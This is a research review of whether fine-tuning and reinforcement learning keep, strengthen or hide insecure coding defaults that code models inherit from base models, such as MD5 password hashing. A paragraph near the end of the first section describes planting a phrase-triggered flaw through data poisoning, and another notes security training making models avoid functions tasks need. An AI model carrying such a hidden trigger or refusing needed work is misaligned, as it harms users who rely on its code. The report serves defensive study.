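# Inherited vulnerabilities in fine-tuned code models: does post-training keep, worsen or remove a base model's insecure defaults?

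## How code models are built and what an insecure default is

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs, either by continuing code that a programmer has begun or by answering a request in plain English. Most companies build one by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text and code, and training it further until it follows instructions and solves programming tasks. The base model learned from public code, much of which is insecure, with flaws such as outdated hash functions, short encryption keys and passwords written into the source. Code models produce insecure code too. In *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) gave five models prompts likely to draw out faulty code, and almost half of the resulting snippets contained bugs, often ones that an attacker could exploit. How further training affects this tendency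 is an open question.

### From public code to a coding product

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text and code. They adjust its parameters to raise the probability it assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it, which means minimising −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. This objective does not measure whether a program works or is safe to run.

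According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the first version of The Stack, a public dataset that many developers use, had 3.1 terabytes of openly licensed code in 358 programming languages, and the second has about 900 billion tokens. The compilers removed duplicates and checked licences, but neither step makes the remaining code more secure.

Post-training here means all training applied to the finished base model. It comes in several kinds, and a product may go through all of them.

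Continued pretraining keeps the training objective but changes the data, usually to a mix with much more code. OpenAI made Codex, the model behind the first GitHub Copilot, in roughly this way. According to Ji and colleagues, OpenAI trained a version of the general model GPT-3 on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. Instruction tuning trains a model on pairs of a request and a good answer, raising the probability of the answer given the request. If another model wrote the answers, the procedure is also distillation.

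Preference training uses two answers to the same request, one better than the other, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. For security, the pair can be a secure and an insecure version of the same program. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) points out that the two versions differ only in a few small regions, so most of the text in a pair has no bearing on security.

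In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, some procedure scores it, and training raises the expected score. A common score for code is whether the program passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks that given inputs produce the right outputs. A login function built on a broken hash passes them as long as users can log in. Ji and colleagues complain more generally that developers seldom train for security and aim instead at functional benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent product that went through most of this sequence. Cursor started from another company's model, continued pretraining it on mostly code to add knowledge, briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its work on long, realistic problems.

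### One password, three programs

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that stores a new user's password, and says nothing about security. A competent program stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. At the next login, the program hashes what the user types and compares the two hashes. Someone who steals the database cannot reverse the hashes, but can hash common passwords and look for matches, so the users' protection depends on how much computation each guess takes.

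Here are three ways a model might write the central line in Python:

```python
hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()
bcrypt.hashpw(password.encode(), bcrypt.gensalt(rounds=12))
```

Andersson and Monperrus (2026) note in *Evaluating Cryptographic API Misuse Detectors for Go* that since 2004 attackers have had practical ways to construct two inputs with the same MD5 hash. MD5 is also very fast, which is a worse fault when it is used for passwords.

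SHA-256 has no such break, but it was also designed to be fast, which makes it unsuitable for passwords. *Use of a broken or weak cryptographic hashing algorithm on sensitive data*, a documentation page for GitHub's code-checking tool CodeQL, labels SHA-256 GOOD for checking a certificate and BAD for hashing a password, even with a salt. A salt is a random value, different for each user, that is hashed with the password so that two people with the same password get different records and a thief cannot prepare a table of hashes in advance.

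The third line uses bcrypt, which is deliberately slow. Each step up in its cost setting doubles the work, so a cost of 12 means 2¹² = 4,096 rounds for every guess. The function also adds a salt automatically. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, requires this kind of scheme, with a salt and a cost factor that makes guessing take a lot of computation.

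Which password hashes count as "suitable" changes over time. Whited (2026), in *Best practices for password hashing and storage*, a working draft from the internet standards body IETF, recommends the newer Argon2 for all new systems and keeps bcrypt, with a work factor of 12 or more, for old ones. CodeQL's page still lists bcrypt among the strong choices. A study that counts bcrypt as secure follows common practice, though a stricter grader could mark bcrypt down.

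An insecure default is the insecure way of doing a task that a model tends to choose when the user doesn't mention security. The same model can use MD5 to hash passwords on one attempt and bcrypt on the next, so a default shows up as a rate over many attempts. If the user asks for MD5 by name, the model's use of it isn't evidence about its default. MD5 also isn't a weakness in every program, since it works well enough for finding duplicate files on one's own disk.

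Models also have insecure defaults when they write encryption code. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) describes models that were asked only for a Python function that encrypts with AES, the standard cipher. They wrote the key into the source code and used ECB mode, which turns identical blocks of text into identical blocks of ciphertext, revealing patterns in the text. AES itself is sound, so a reader who checked only the name of the cipher would miss both flaws.

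### Finding weaknesses and counting them

To count such faults, most researchers use the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit. MITRE's *History* explains that the groupings MITRE had drawn up for an earlier list of vulnerabilities were too rough for the makers of code-checking tools. Broad CWE entries contain narrower ones. CWE-327 covers broken or risky cryptographic algorithms in general, and CWE-328 covers weak hashes. MITRE's *CWE-916*, an entry under CWE-328, covers password hashes that take too little effort to compute, and has its own sub-entries for missing and predictable salts. The MD5 line above fits several of these entries, while the SHA-256 line fits mainly CWE-916.

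Which CWE number a study reports is therefore partly a matter of choice. *From Vulnerabilities to Remediation* (Basic and Giaretta, 2024), a review whose 2026 version covers 102 studies, tabulates the weaknesses that 21 of them found in generated code. Six of the 21 list CWE-327, but only one lists CWE-916. It seems more likely that few studies looked for fast password hashes separately, or gave them their own number, than that models rarely use them.

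Researchers mostly look for weaknesses with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some analysers match text patterns, and others trace how data moves through the program. A security test runs the code. For example, a test could store the same password for two users and check that the records differ. This would expose the missing salt in the first two lines, but a salted MD5 would pass.

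These verdicts are used to calculate several rates. The vulnerable-output rate is the share of generated programs in which a stated detector finds a weakness, and the secure rate is the share in which it finds none of the weaknesses tested. Neither rate measures whether the program works. A function that returns an empty string contains no weak hash, so a model could improve its secure rate by writing useless code. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* warns that security training can lead a model to avoid certain risk-prone functions even where the task needs them. The functional-and-secure rate accounts for this by measuring the share of programs that both do the task and pass the security check.

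Coding benchmarks often use another measure, pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the unit tests. If c of n sampled programs pass, the estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For k = 1 this is c/n. When pass@k is used to measure security, larger values of k overstate how safe the model is for a user who accepts the first answer, since a safe fourth answer doesn't help that user.

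All these rates share a flaw, which is that they count code as secure when the detector raises no warning. Bandit's *B324*, a check in a popular Python analyser, looks for MD4, MD5 and SHA-1, so it does not flag the SHA-256 line. The MD5 rule in another analyser, Semgrep's *insecure-hash-algorithm-md5*, recommends SHA-256 or SHA-3 as the replacement, but these are also weak choices for passwords. CodeQL's rule flags SHA-256 on a password but does not check for a salt. If post-training moved a model from MD5 to plain SHA-256, the model would therefore appear fixed under Bandit's check but almost unchanged under CodeQL's.

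A small change of style can have the same effect. In 2017 a bug report, Bandit's *Insecure hash functions created by hashlib.new() should be flagged*, showed that the tool caught `hashlib.md5()` and missed the identical hash written as `hashlib.new('md5')`. The maintainers have since fixed it, but the case shows how a comparison can go wrong. If p is the true share of weak programs, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of sound programs that it wrongly flags, then

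measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p).

If 60% of a model's programs are weak (p = 60%), and the detector flags all of them (s = 100%) and no others (f = 0), the measured rate is 60%. If post-training then removes no weaknesses but changes half of the weak programs to a form the detector misses, s falls to 50% and the measured rate falls to 30%, although p is still 60%.

Detectors certainly disagree, and it is hard to say how much they miss. Andersson and Monperrus ran four of them on 328 open-source Go projects. Each tool covered between 4 and 13 of 14 types of cryptographic misuse, and all four agreed on only 1.3% of the places that any of them flagged. Uneven coverage explains part of the disagreement, but not the figures for insecure random numbers. One tool reported 2,517 cases, two others reported 14 and 17, and a fourth reported none, although it is supposed to support the check. The tools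 also raise false alarms. Of five short encryption keys that three of the tools flagged, four were in mock or example code where they did no harm. The fifth, a 1024-bit RSA key, was a real fault, and the tool with the widest coverage missed it.

Basic and Giaretta decline to compare vulnerability rates across studies because the tasks, datasets and set-ups differ too much. It is cleaner to compare a sibling pair, meaning a base model and a post-trained version of it, on the same tasks with the same detector. Even then, a change in coding style can shift s, so it helps to read a sample of the programs the detector passed.

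### Preserved, amplified, removed or masked

Post-training can preserve, amplify, remove or mask a given weakness. In a sibling pair, the base model produces vulnerable output at rate v₀ and the post-trained model at rate v₁. The weakness is preserved if v₁ is about equal to v₀ and amplified if v₁ is clearly higher. If v₁ is clearly lower, the tendency may be gone (removal) or may remain and return when conditions change (masking), and a single test cannot show which.

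The second test repeats the same task under different conditions, such as in another programming language, inside an existing file of older code, or in a request that lists the password along with five other features. It has to be run on both models, because hard enough conditions may raise any model's rate of writing the weakness. The figures below are invented, with the base model's rate set at 60% of programs in both tests.

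| Outcome | Post-trained model, plain request | Post-trained model, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved | 58% | 61% |
| Amplified | 80% | 78% |
| Removed | 4% | 5% |
| Masked | 4% | 55% |

Real data will be less clear-cut. If the rate falls from 60% to 10% but rises back to 30% in the second test, post-training has partly removed the insecure default and partly masked it. Chance also makes it harder to tell whether a default was preserved or amplified. With 100 independent programs from each model and a true rate near 50%, chance alone will often produce a gap of ten percentage points, and occasionally one of 14 or more. Repeated answers to a few prompts are not independent, which widens the margin of error further.

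Masking is easier to establish than removal. One well-chosen change of conditions can reveal masking, but tests can establish removal only for the conditions they cover, so a wider range of conditions supports a stronger claim. Masking in this sense does not imply concealment. If a model learned to use bcrypt in Python but still writes MD5 in Go, and researchers tested only Python, it counts as masked even though the training just failed to carry over to Go.

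The weaknesses this report covers are ordinary habits that the base model learned from code programmers had published. Someone can also plant a particular flaw deliberately by adding chosen examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. Basic and Giaretta treat poisoning as a separate research question, and Ji and colleagues also distinguish attacks on a model from the insecure code it produces without an attacker. Rates of insecure code are not always enough to distinguish a planted flaw from an inherited one. If a planted flaw appears only when the request contains a certain phrase, the model would have a low rate on the plain test and a high rate on a test that happened to include the phrase. Masking produces the same pattern, so telling them apart would require knowing what was in the training data.

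## Why training would keep or strengthen a base model's habits

A working login function passes its unit tests whether it hashes passwords with MD5 or bcrypt, so passing doesn't depend on choosing the more secure one. How this affects a model's habits depends on the kind of training. Reinforcement learning is the easiest kind to analyse because its standard form has an exact solution.

### The formula and its consequence

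A model trained only for reward can drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then maximises

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the request, y is a program and R is its reward. The starting model writes y with probability π₀(y | x), and the model in training writes it with probability π(y | x). The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the programs that the model in training writes. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. The developer chooses β, and a larger β means that a change must bring in more reward to be worthwhile. The starting model is often an instruction-tuned version, in which case π₀ describes that version and not the base model.

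*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Treat the probability of each program as a number to choose, require that the numbers add up to one, and set the derivative to zero:

R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Here λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. Solving for π gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β).

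*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to work in control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), which language model researchers later largely rediscovered.

Now let w be a working program that hashes the password with MD5, and s a working program that uses bcrypt. Dividing one probability by the other gives

π*(w)/π*(s) = π₀(w)/π₀(s) · exp((R(w) − R(s))/β).

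If both programs pass the tests and earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds stay the same as in the starting model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that for this reason the usual settings, a small β and equal rewards for all correct answers, tend to define a target with a single peak. GX-Chen and colleagues also note that lowering β further doesn't help the rarer answer, because β drops out of the odds when the rewards are equal.

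Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model writes the weak version 30% of the time and the secure version 70% of the time, and that all its programs work. If both versions earn the same reward, the weak share stays at 30%. If the weak version earns 0.1 more and β is 0.05, its odds rise from 0.3/0.7 ≈ 0.43 by a factor of exp(0.1/0.05) ≈ 7.4, to about 3.2 to 1, which is a share of about 76%. The table gives the weak share for other values of β.

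| β | Weak version earns 0.1 less | Equal reward | Weak version earns 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 21% | 30% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 30% | 76% |
| 0.01 | under 0.01% | 30% | over 99.9% |

A gap of 0.1 could easily arise by accident. A bonus for fast programs would favour MD5, because bcrypt is deliberately slow. A preference for short answers might also favour MD5, because the MD5 line needs no extra library.

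Unequal pass rates can have a similar effect even if every working program gets the same reward. Suppose 95% of the weak attempts pass the tests but only 70% of the secure ones do, perhaps because the model makes more mistakes with the less familiar library. Then 28.5% of all attempts are weak programs that pass, and 49% are secure programs that pass. If β is small, training removes nearly all the failing programs, and the share of weak programs rises from 30% to about 37%.

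### Sharpening

A product can also strengthen a habit without any training, through the way it picks tokens. Suppose a single token decides between the weak and the secure version, and the model gives the weak one a probability of 60%. If the product always picks the most likely token, every user gets the weak version. Sampling at a temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales, so at T = 0.6 the 60% becomes about 66%. If the weak version starts at 40% instead, lowering the temperature below 1 makes it less common, and it disappears when the product always picks the most likely token. A base model sampled at T = 1 could therefore look quite different from a tuned sibling that always picks the most likely token, even if training had not changed the habit.

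Training can sharpen output too, especially where the penalty is weak or missing. *ReCode* (2025), for example, leaves the penalty out of its recipe for code generation. Without the penalty (β = 0), any mix of working programs scores as well as any other, so which mix the model ends up producing depends on the path training takes.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out that path for an idealised model that chooses directly among a few outcomes. For outcomes i and j,

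d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward. Two programs with the same reward have the same advantage, so the more probable one pulls ahead for as long as that advantage is positive. It is positive only while some other programs score lower. Failing programs therefore drive the drift, although they have nothing to do with the choice of hash.

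In another invented example, half of a model's programs fail, 30% work and use MD5, and 20% work and use bcrypt. If we treat these as three outcomes and follow the equation until only 1% of programs fail, MD5's share of the working programs rises from 60% to about 83%. If the starting shares were swapped, bcrypt would gain the same amount. Sinha and colleagues call the final collapse onto one outcome inevitable, but in this example it would take a very long time because the drift slows as failures become rare.

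With pass/fail rewards and a small β, the ideal model would keep all valid answers in their original proportions, but a real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), training then tends towards a model that puts nearly all its probability on a few valid answers. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove a related result in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*. They study GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same request, and two related algorithms. Under their assumptions about learning rate and answer length, all three make the model concentrate on a single strategy per problem. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this once the reward gap between the best strategy and the next is large enough relative to β. This second proof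 requires a reward gap, so it doesn't cover a secure and an insecure program that score the same.

### Experiments on habits from pretraining

Most of the experiments below use mathematics and none measure security, but they show what happens to a habit that a model acquired before reinforcement learning began.

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million or 1 billion parameters from scratch, so they knew what was in the pretraining data. For some models, the data included three sets of worked maths problems in recognisable formats, two with solutions in code and one with solutions in ordinary language. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on grade-school problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Within the first pass over the problems, a small model pretrained on all three sets was writing almost entirely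 in one of the code formats. Raising the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some answers in ordinary language.

The format that won was usually, but not always, the one in which the model had been most accurate. In one run, a format with 28% of the starting answers displaced one with 62%. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of the more common format in the pretraining data. The starting shares hardly changed, but the more common format now won even though it was less accurate, and the final model did worse. Neither run fits the formula well. With a small β, each format should have kept roughly its share of the correct answers, and one should have taken over completely only if the other was almost never correct.

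The closest parallel to an insecure default in the same experiments is a choice of quotation marks. One model, trained on a single set of code solutions, sometimes put the descriptions at the top of its functions in single quotation marks and sometimes in double. During reinforcement learning it settled on one kind. The choice doesn't affect the answer, so the reward was presumably equal and, under the formula, the mix would not have changed. Drift of the kind that Sinha and colleagues describe would produce this result. This is one observation in a very small model, but it suggests that test-only training could settle a choice between MD5 and bcrypt in the same way.

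Reinforcement learning can also teach a model which of its habits suits which problem. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model arithmetic puzzles in an unfamiliar notation, which it could solve by working forwards or backwards. They first tuned versions of the model on forward solutions, backward solutions or a mixture, then trained each version with GRPO (β = 0.05) on harder puzzles. The forward-only versions levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only ones at about 50%. The mixed versions reached at least 95% in all three runs because they learned which method suited which puzzle, and no new method appeared. By analogy, a model that knows both MD5 and bcrypt could learn when to use each, but only if the reward depended on the choice.

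Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many attempts at each problem to see whether reinforcement learning had taught them new methods. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the models they were trained from overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern was similar on programming problems, where the starting models had already been instruction-tuned. In one maths run, single-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while success within 256 attempts fell. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't preserve variety. It left first-attempt accuracy about the same and made success within 128 attempts much lower, which is hard to reconcile with what Zhao and colleagues saw.

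Reinforcement learning has also taught models new skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that knew two functions separately learned to apply one to the result of the other. Qu argues that the outcome depends on the starting model. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can make them more frequent. If it has only the parts, it may learn to combine them, but Qu found that small models that could reliably carry out every part still failed to improve when they never produced a complete solution in training. A model that uses bcrypt in one program out of five already produces complete solutions. To make it use bcrypt more often, training has to reward bcrypt over the insecure alternatives, which tests alone don't do.

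Even rewards that carry no information can strengthen a habit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the maths model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on a standard maths test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 with correct rewards. This family of models tends to reason by writing out code that it doesn't run, and training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%. Models from other families often gained nothing.

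Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a limit on how much one update can change the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token at 60% can rise to 72% in one step, while a token at 5% can rise only to 6%, so one update can strengthen a common habit more than a rare one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that this explains the better scores. They calculate that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn anything from it, and they report gains in other model families too. But they also find that clipping makes output more deterministic, which is the finding that matters for an insecure default. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute without settling it and adds a third explanation, that the model had already seen much of the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for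 54.6% of them, against 3.8% for a Llama model.

Informative rewards can also move a model away from an old habit. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that correct rewards on logic puzzles made the general model Qwen2.5-7B write code in fewer of its answers, while random and formatting rewards had no significant effect on this. The correct rewards presumably favoured reasoning in words. Ordinary unit tests don't favour bcrypt in the same way. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give the similar example of a program that passes a formula to Python's `eval`, which is risky even when it works. They add a security term to the reward to discourage this shortcut.

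### Habits that come with new data

Instruction tuning, by contrast, should teach the model to use each solution about as often as the data does, given enough examples. The mixed versions in *Select and Improve* were tuned on puzzles that each came with a forward or a backward solution at random. Before reinforcement learning, these models also chose between the two at random.

If 45% of the password functions in an instruction dataset use MD5, tuning pulls the model's own rate towards 45%. A base model that uses MD5 60% of the time would improve, while one that uses it 30% of the time would get worse. Continued pretraining on public code works the same way. If a dataset has no password functions, tuning on it does not directly affect the habit, which may survive or may shift as a side effect of the other examples.

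Much instruction data comes from other models, so its insecure answers may reflect those models' defaults. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs from nine models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Ghanem notes that two models can end up with similar errors because they share a base model or a teacher. Discarding the teacher's programs that fail tests wouldn't help much, since insecure programs mostly pass the same tests as secure ones.

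Models also pick up small conventions this way. GPT-3.5 wrote one of the code datasets that Zhao and colleagues used, and it copied the question into each function's docstring. Their models learned to do the same, and reinforcement learning made them do it more often.

New data can also remove a default. Yue and colleagues found that a model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts, so distillation can add methods that the base lacked. Distillation could replace a student's habit of hashing passwords with MD5 if the teacher always used Argon2, or strengthen that habit if the teacher used MD5 more often than the student did.

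### Predictions that can be checked

Comparing sibling models at the same temperature can distinguish several of these predictions. If the KL penalty works as the formula describes, reinforcement learning on tests alone should not change the ratio of weak to secure programs among those that pass. A change in the overall vulnerable-output rate wouldn't refute this, since a change in the pass rate can alter that rate by itself.

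If reinforcement learning sharpens the model's existing preferences, it should raise the rate of weak code on tasks where the starting model chose the weak version more than half the time, and lower it on tasks where that rate was below half. The average over all tasks could stay flat while the rates on individual tasks changed a lot, so researchers need to report results task by task. They also need to compare models from just before and just after reinforcement learning, because a comparison with the original base model would include the effects of instruction tuning.

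The useful tasks for testing a distilled model are those where its teacher and base model have different defaults. If the teacher mostly writes bcrypt and the base mostly writes MD5, a student that has moved towards bcrypt probably got it from the teacher's data. Sampling the base model repeatedly before reinforcement learning can show whether there is a secure version to amplify. If bcrypt never appears in a thousand attempts, a reward favouring it would have almost nothing to work on.

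## Comparing base models with their own tuned versions

The theory above predicts how training changes a model, so the most direct test is to compare the model before and after. A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, number of parameters and pretraining data, so any difference in how often they produce insecure code comes from post-training or from how the testers ran them.

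Comparisons across model families are much harder to interpret because the models differ in several ways at once. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models but, for this reason, treated only the comparison between two sizes of Code Llama as a controlled test of size. Comparing a base model with its own tuned version has limits too. A published "instruct" model may have gone through instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and the comparison shows only their combined effect. Both versions also have to be public, which rules out most commercial models.

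### Three pairs on ordinary tasks

Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, including three base models paired with their tuned versions. They mainly studied files that already contain an insecure instruction, where tuning lowered the rate of vulnerable output by at most about 8 percentage points. Their baseline results, from 700 ordinary Python tasks, bear more directly on insecure defaults. Each model wrote one program per task, and a program counted as vulnerable if any of five detectors, including Bandit and a small language model, reported a weakness of at least medium severity.

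| Pair | Base model | Tuned model | Fall (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | 4.7% | about 3.0% | 1.7 | −0.3 to 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.6% | 3.6% | 1.0 | −1.1 to 3.1 |
| Granite 4.0, 3B | 4.4% | 1.7% | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |

The 3.0% for the tuned DeepSeek-Coder comes from a published difference between the study's two conditions. The intervals follow from the rates by the usual formula for two independent samples,

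(v₀ − v₁) ± 1.96 · √(v₀(1 − v₀)/n + v₁(1 − v₁)/n)

with n = 700. For Granite, this gives 2.7 ± 1.8 points. Only the Granite interval clearly excludes no change.

The formula probably gives too wide an interval, because both models in a pair attempted the same tasks. The DeepSeek-Coder rates correspond to 33 vulnerable programs from the base model and 21 from the tuned one. If both models wrote vulnerable programs for 15 of the same tasks, a paired calculation would give an interval of about 0.3 to 3.1 percentage points, which excludes zero. Munir and colleagues have released the programs, so anyone can check the overlap. Across all three pairs, 96 of 2,100 programs were vulnerable before tuning and 58 after, a fall of 1.8 points with a rough interval of 0.7 to 2.9.

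Tuning probably lowered the measured rate a little, but it is less certain that it made the models' code more secure. At rates this low, false alarms can make up much of the count. If 2% of programs are vulnerable and the detectors catch all of them but also flag 2% of the rest, the measured rate is about 4%, and about half of the flagged programs are false alarms. A tuned model that writes tidier code could trigger fewer false alarms and so lower its measured rate, even if its code has just as many vulnerabilities.

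The two versions also received different prompts. Tuned models got their official chat format, while base models got a plain text prompt with headings for the task, the input and the completed code. A base model may keep writing after finishing the function, up to the 500-token limit, which gives the detectors more to flag.

Both versions always picked the most likely token, so a weak choice never appeared if the secure one was more likely. Tuning could lower a model's probability of choosing MD5 over bcrypt from 40% to 5%, or raise it to 45%, without changing the results.

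The choice of tasks is the study's biggest limit for this question. Munir and colleagues describe the tasks as mostly ordinary Python work with little opportunity for a vulnerability, and they did not choose them to expose weak cryptography. If 20 of the 700 tasks called for a password hash, a model that switched from MD5 to bcrypt on all of them would lower its overall rate by 2.9 points, slightly more than Granite's entire drop. If only two tasks did, the same switch would lower the rate by about 0.3 points, which would be too small to distinguish from noise.

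### Larger models, release by release

The models in these pairs have 3 to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For larger models, the nearest substitute is to compare successive releases of the same model. Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, ran 32 models on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks in five programming languages. For each task, one set of tests checks whether the program works and another runs it on an input designed to trigger a particular weakness. The prompts don't mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, so the figures are much less noisy than those from single attempts.

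Their main measure is the share of programs that work minus the share that both work and pass the security test. For single attempts, this is the share of programs that work but are insecure. With fifty attempts, it is the expected share of tasks on which at least one attempt works but none both works and is secure.

In four of the families, the first and second flagship releases had the same number of parameters, so a change in size can't explain any difference between them. They are not true sibling pairs, though, because all of these models had already been post-trained, and two releases of the same size may not share their pretraining.

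| Step | Parameters | Change in gap, one attempt (points) | Change in gap, fifty attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 to V3.2 | 671B | −1.1 | −11.4* |
| GLM 4.5 to 4.7 | 355B | −1.4 | +4.2* |
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | 1T | +0.5 | +3.6* |
| MiniMax M2.1 to M2.5 | 230B | +1.0 | −0.2 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

None of these steps made a significant difference for a user who accepts the first answer. The results over fifty attempts varied more. GLM and Kimi became less likely to produce any secure solution on some tasks, although their first answers were about as secure as before. Sharpening would produce this pattern, but it can't fully explain the results, because DeepSeek moved strongly in the other direction.

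Kimi K2.7 Code, a later model in the Kimi family, is the same size as K2 and specialises in programming. Its single-attempt gap was 3.7 points narrower than K2's, a significant difference. By contrast, Qwen's larger coding model was the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weakness types that Santos de Moura and colleagues examined most closely. That model was twice the size of its predecessor and didn't reason before answering, so its specialisation may not explain this result.

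### Adding more training to a finished model

Mou, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Really Trust Code Copilots?*, ran the training themselves. They tuned Llama 2 7B chat, which already followed instructions, on CodeAlpaca, a public set of ordinary programming requests and answers. They then gave both versions 324 unfinished programs to complete. Of these, 54 came from earlier work, and GPT-4o wrote the other 270 as harder variations.

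The secure rate fell from 56.2% to 48.1%, while the pass rate on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.5% to 20.3%. The model's success rate at repairing vulnerable programs also dropped, from 43% to 6%. Mou and colleagues conclude that tuning on code that nobody has reviewed for security can make a model's output less secure.

The evidence that tuning lowered the secure rate is weaker than it looks. Treating the programs as independent gives an interval of roughly 0.3 to 15.7 points for the fall, but the interval should be wider because the 270 variations came from the same 54 scenarios. A language model judged the programs, and it agreed with human reviewers on about three-quarters of the completed ones. On a second benchmark, CyberSecEval, the same tuning raised the secure rate from 23.4% to 29.1%. The experiment's CyberSecEval percentages are all multiples of 1/175, which suggests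 175 tests. With that number, a rise of 5.7 points could easily be chance.

Other comparisons mostly report little change. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a group of models further trained for security work such as analysing threats. The developers worried that this training might encourage insecure code, but they report that the models kept most of the comparison models' secure-coding behaviour on CyberSecEval. He, Vero and colleagues (2024) likewise report that ordinary instruction tuning left models about as insecure as before.

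### Do better coding models write less secure code?

An older finding suggests amplification of insecure defaults. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families and found that the more capable coding models tended to suggest more insecure code. On average, the models failed 30% of the tests. The Meta researchers guessed that models that are better at learning patterns from their training data also learn more of the insecure ones. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) had reported that Codex models of various sizes often chose clearly insecure encryption settings, and that it was unclear whether larger models did better.

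To build the CyberSecEval tests, Bhatt and colleagues searched open-source code for insecure lines using a detector with 189 rules. In some tests, the model being tested received the ten lines before an insecure line and had to continue the code. In others, it received a plain-English request that another language model had written from the insecure code. The same detector then checked the code it produced. In a manual check, 96% of the detector's warnings were correct, and it caught 79% of the insecure programs.

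The study measured ability with BLEU, which counts overlapping sequences of words between the model's answer and the original code, and the original code was insecure in every test. A model that reproduced it closely would score high on quality and fail on security, so some of the correlation between ability and insecure code may come from the design of the test. Code Llama 34B Instruct, the most capable coding model by the study's own account, also doesn't fit the correlation, since it failed only 25% of the tests, which is better than the average.

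Later results don't support a general rule. Yan and colleagues used CodeQL to check for the weakness each task was designed to expose. Code Llama 34B produced that weakness less often than the 7B model on two benchmarks (6.0% against 9.8%, and 9.9% against 19.0%), but more often on CyberSecEval's Python tasks (17.8% against 12.8%). With 321 tasks, that increase could be due to chance, though the way the tasks were built would also favour an increase. In the same study, GPT-4o did worse than the older and weaker GPT-3.5 on the first two benchmarks (15.0% against 7.7%, and 25.6% against 12.4%). These two models differ in training data, tuning and probably size, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered.

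Code Llama started from the base weights of Llama 2, so comparing the two comes closer to testing the effect of training on code. In experiments by Mou and colleagues, Code Llama 7B Instruct completed 68.2% of programs securely, compared with 56.2% for Llama 2 7B chat. Code Llama also did better on CyberSecEval (33.7% compared with 23.4%), the opposite of the 2023 pattern on the same benchmark. The two models also went through different post-training, so training on code may not explain all of the improvement.

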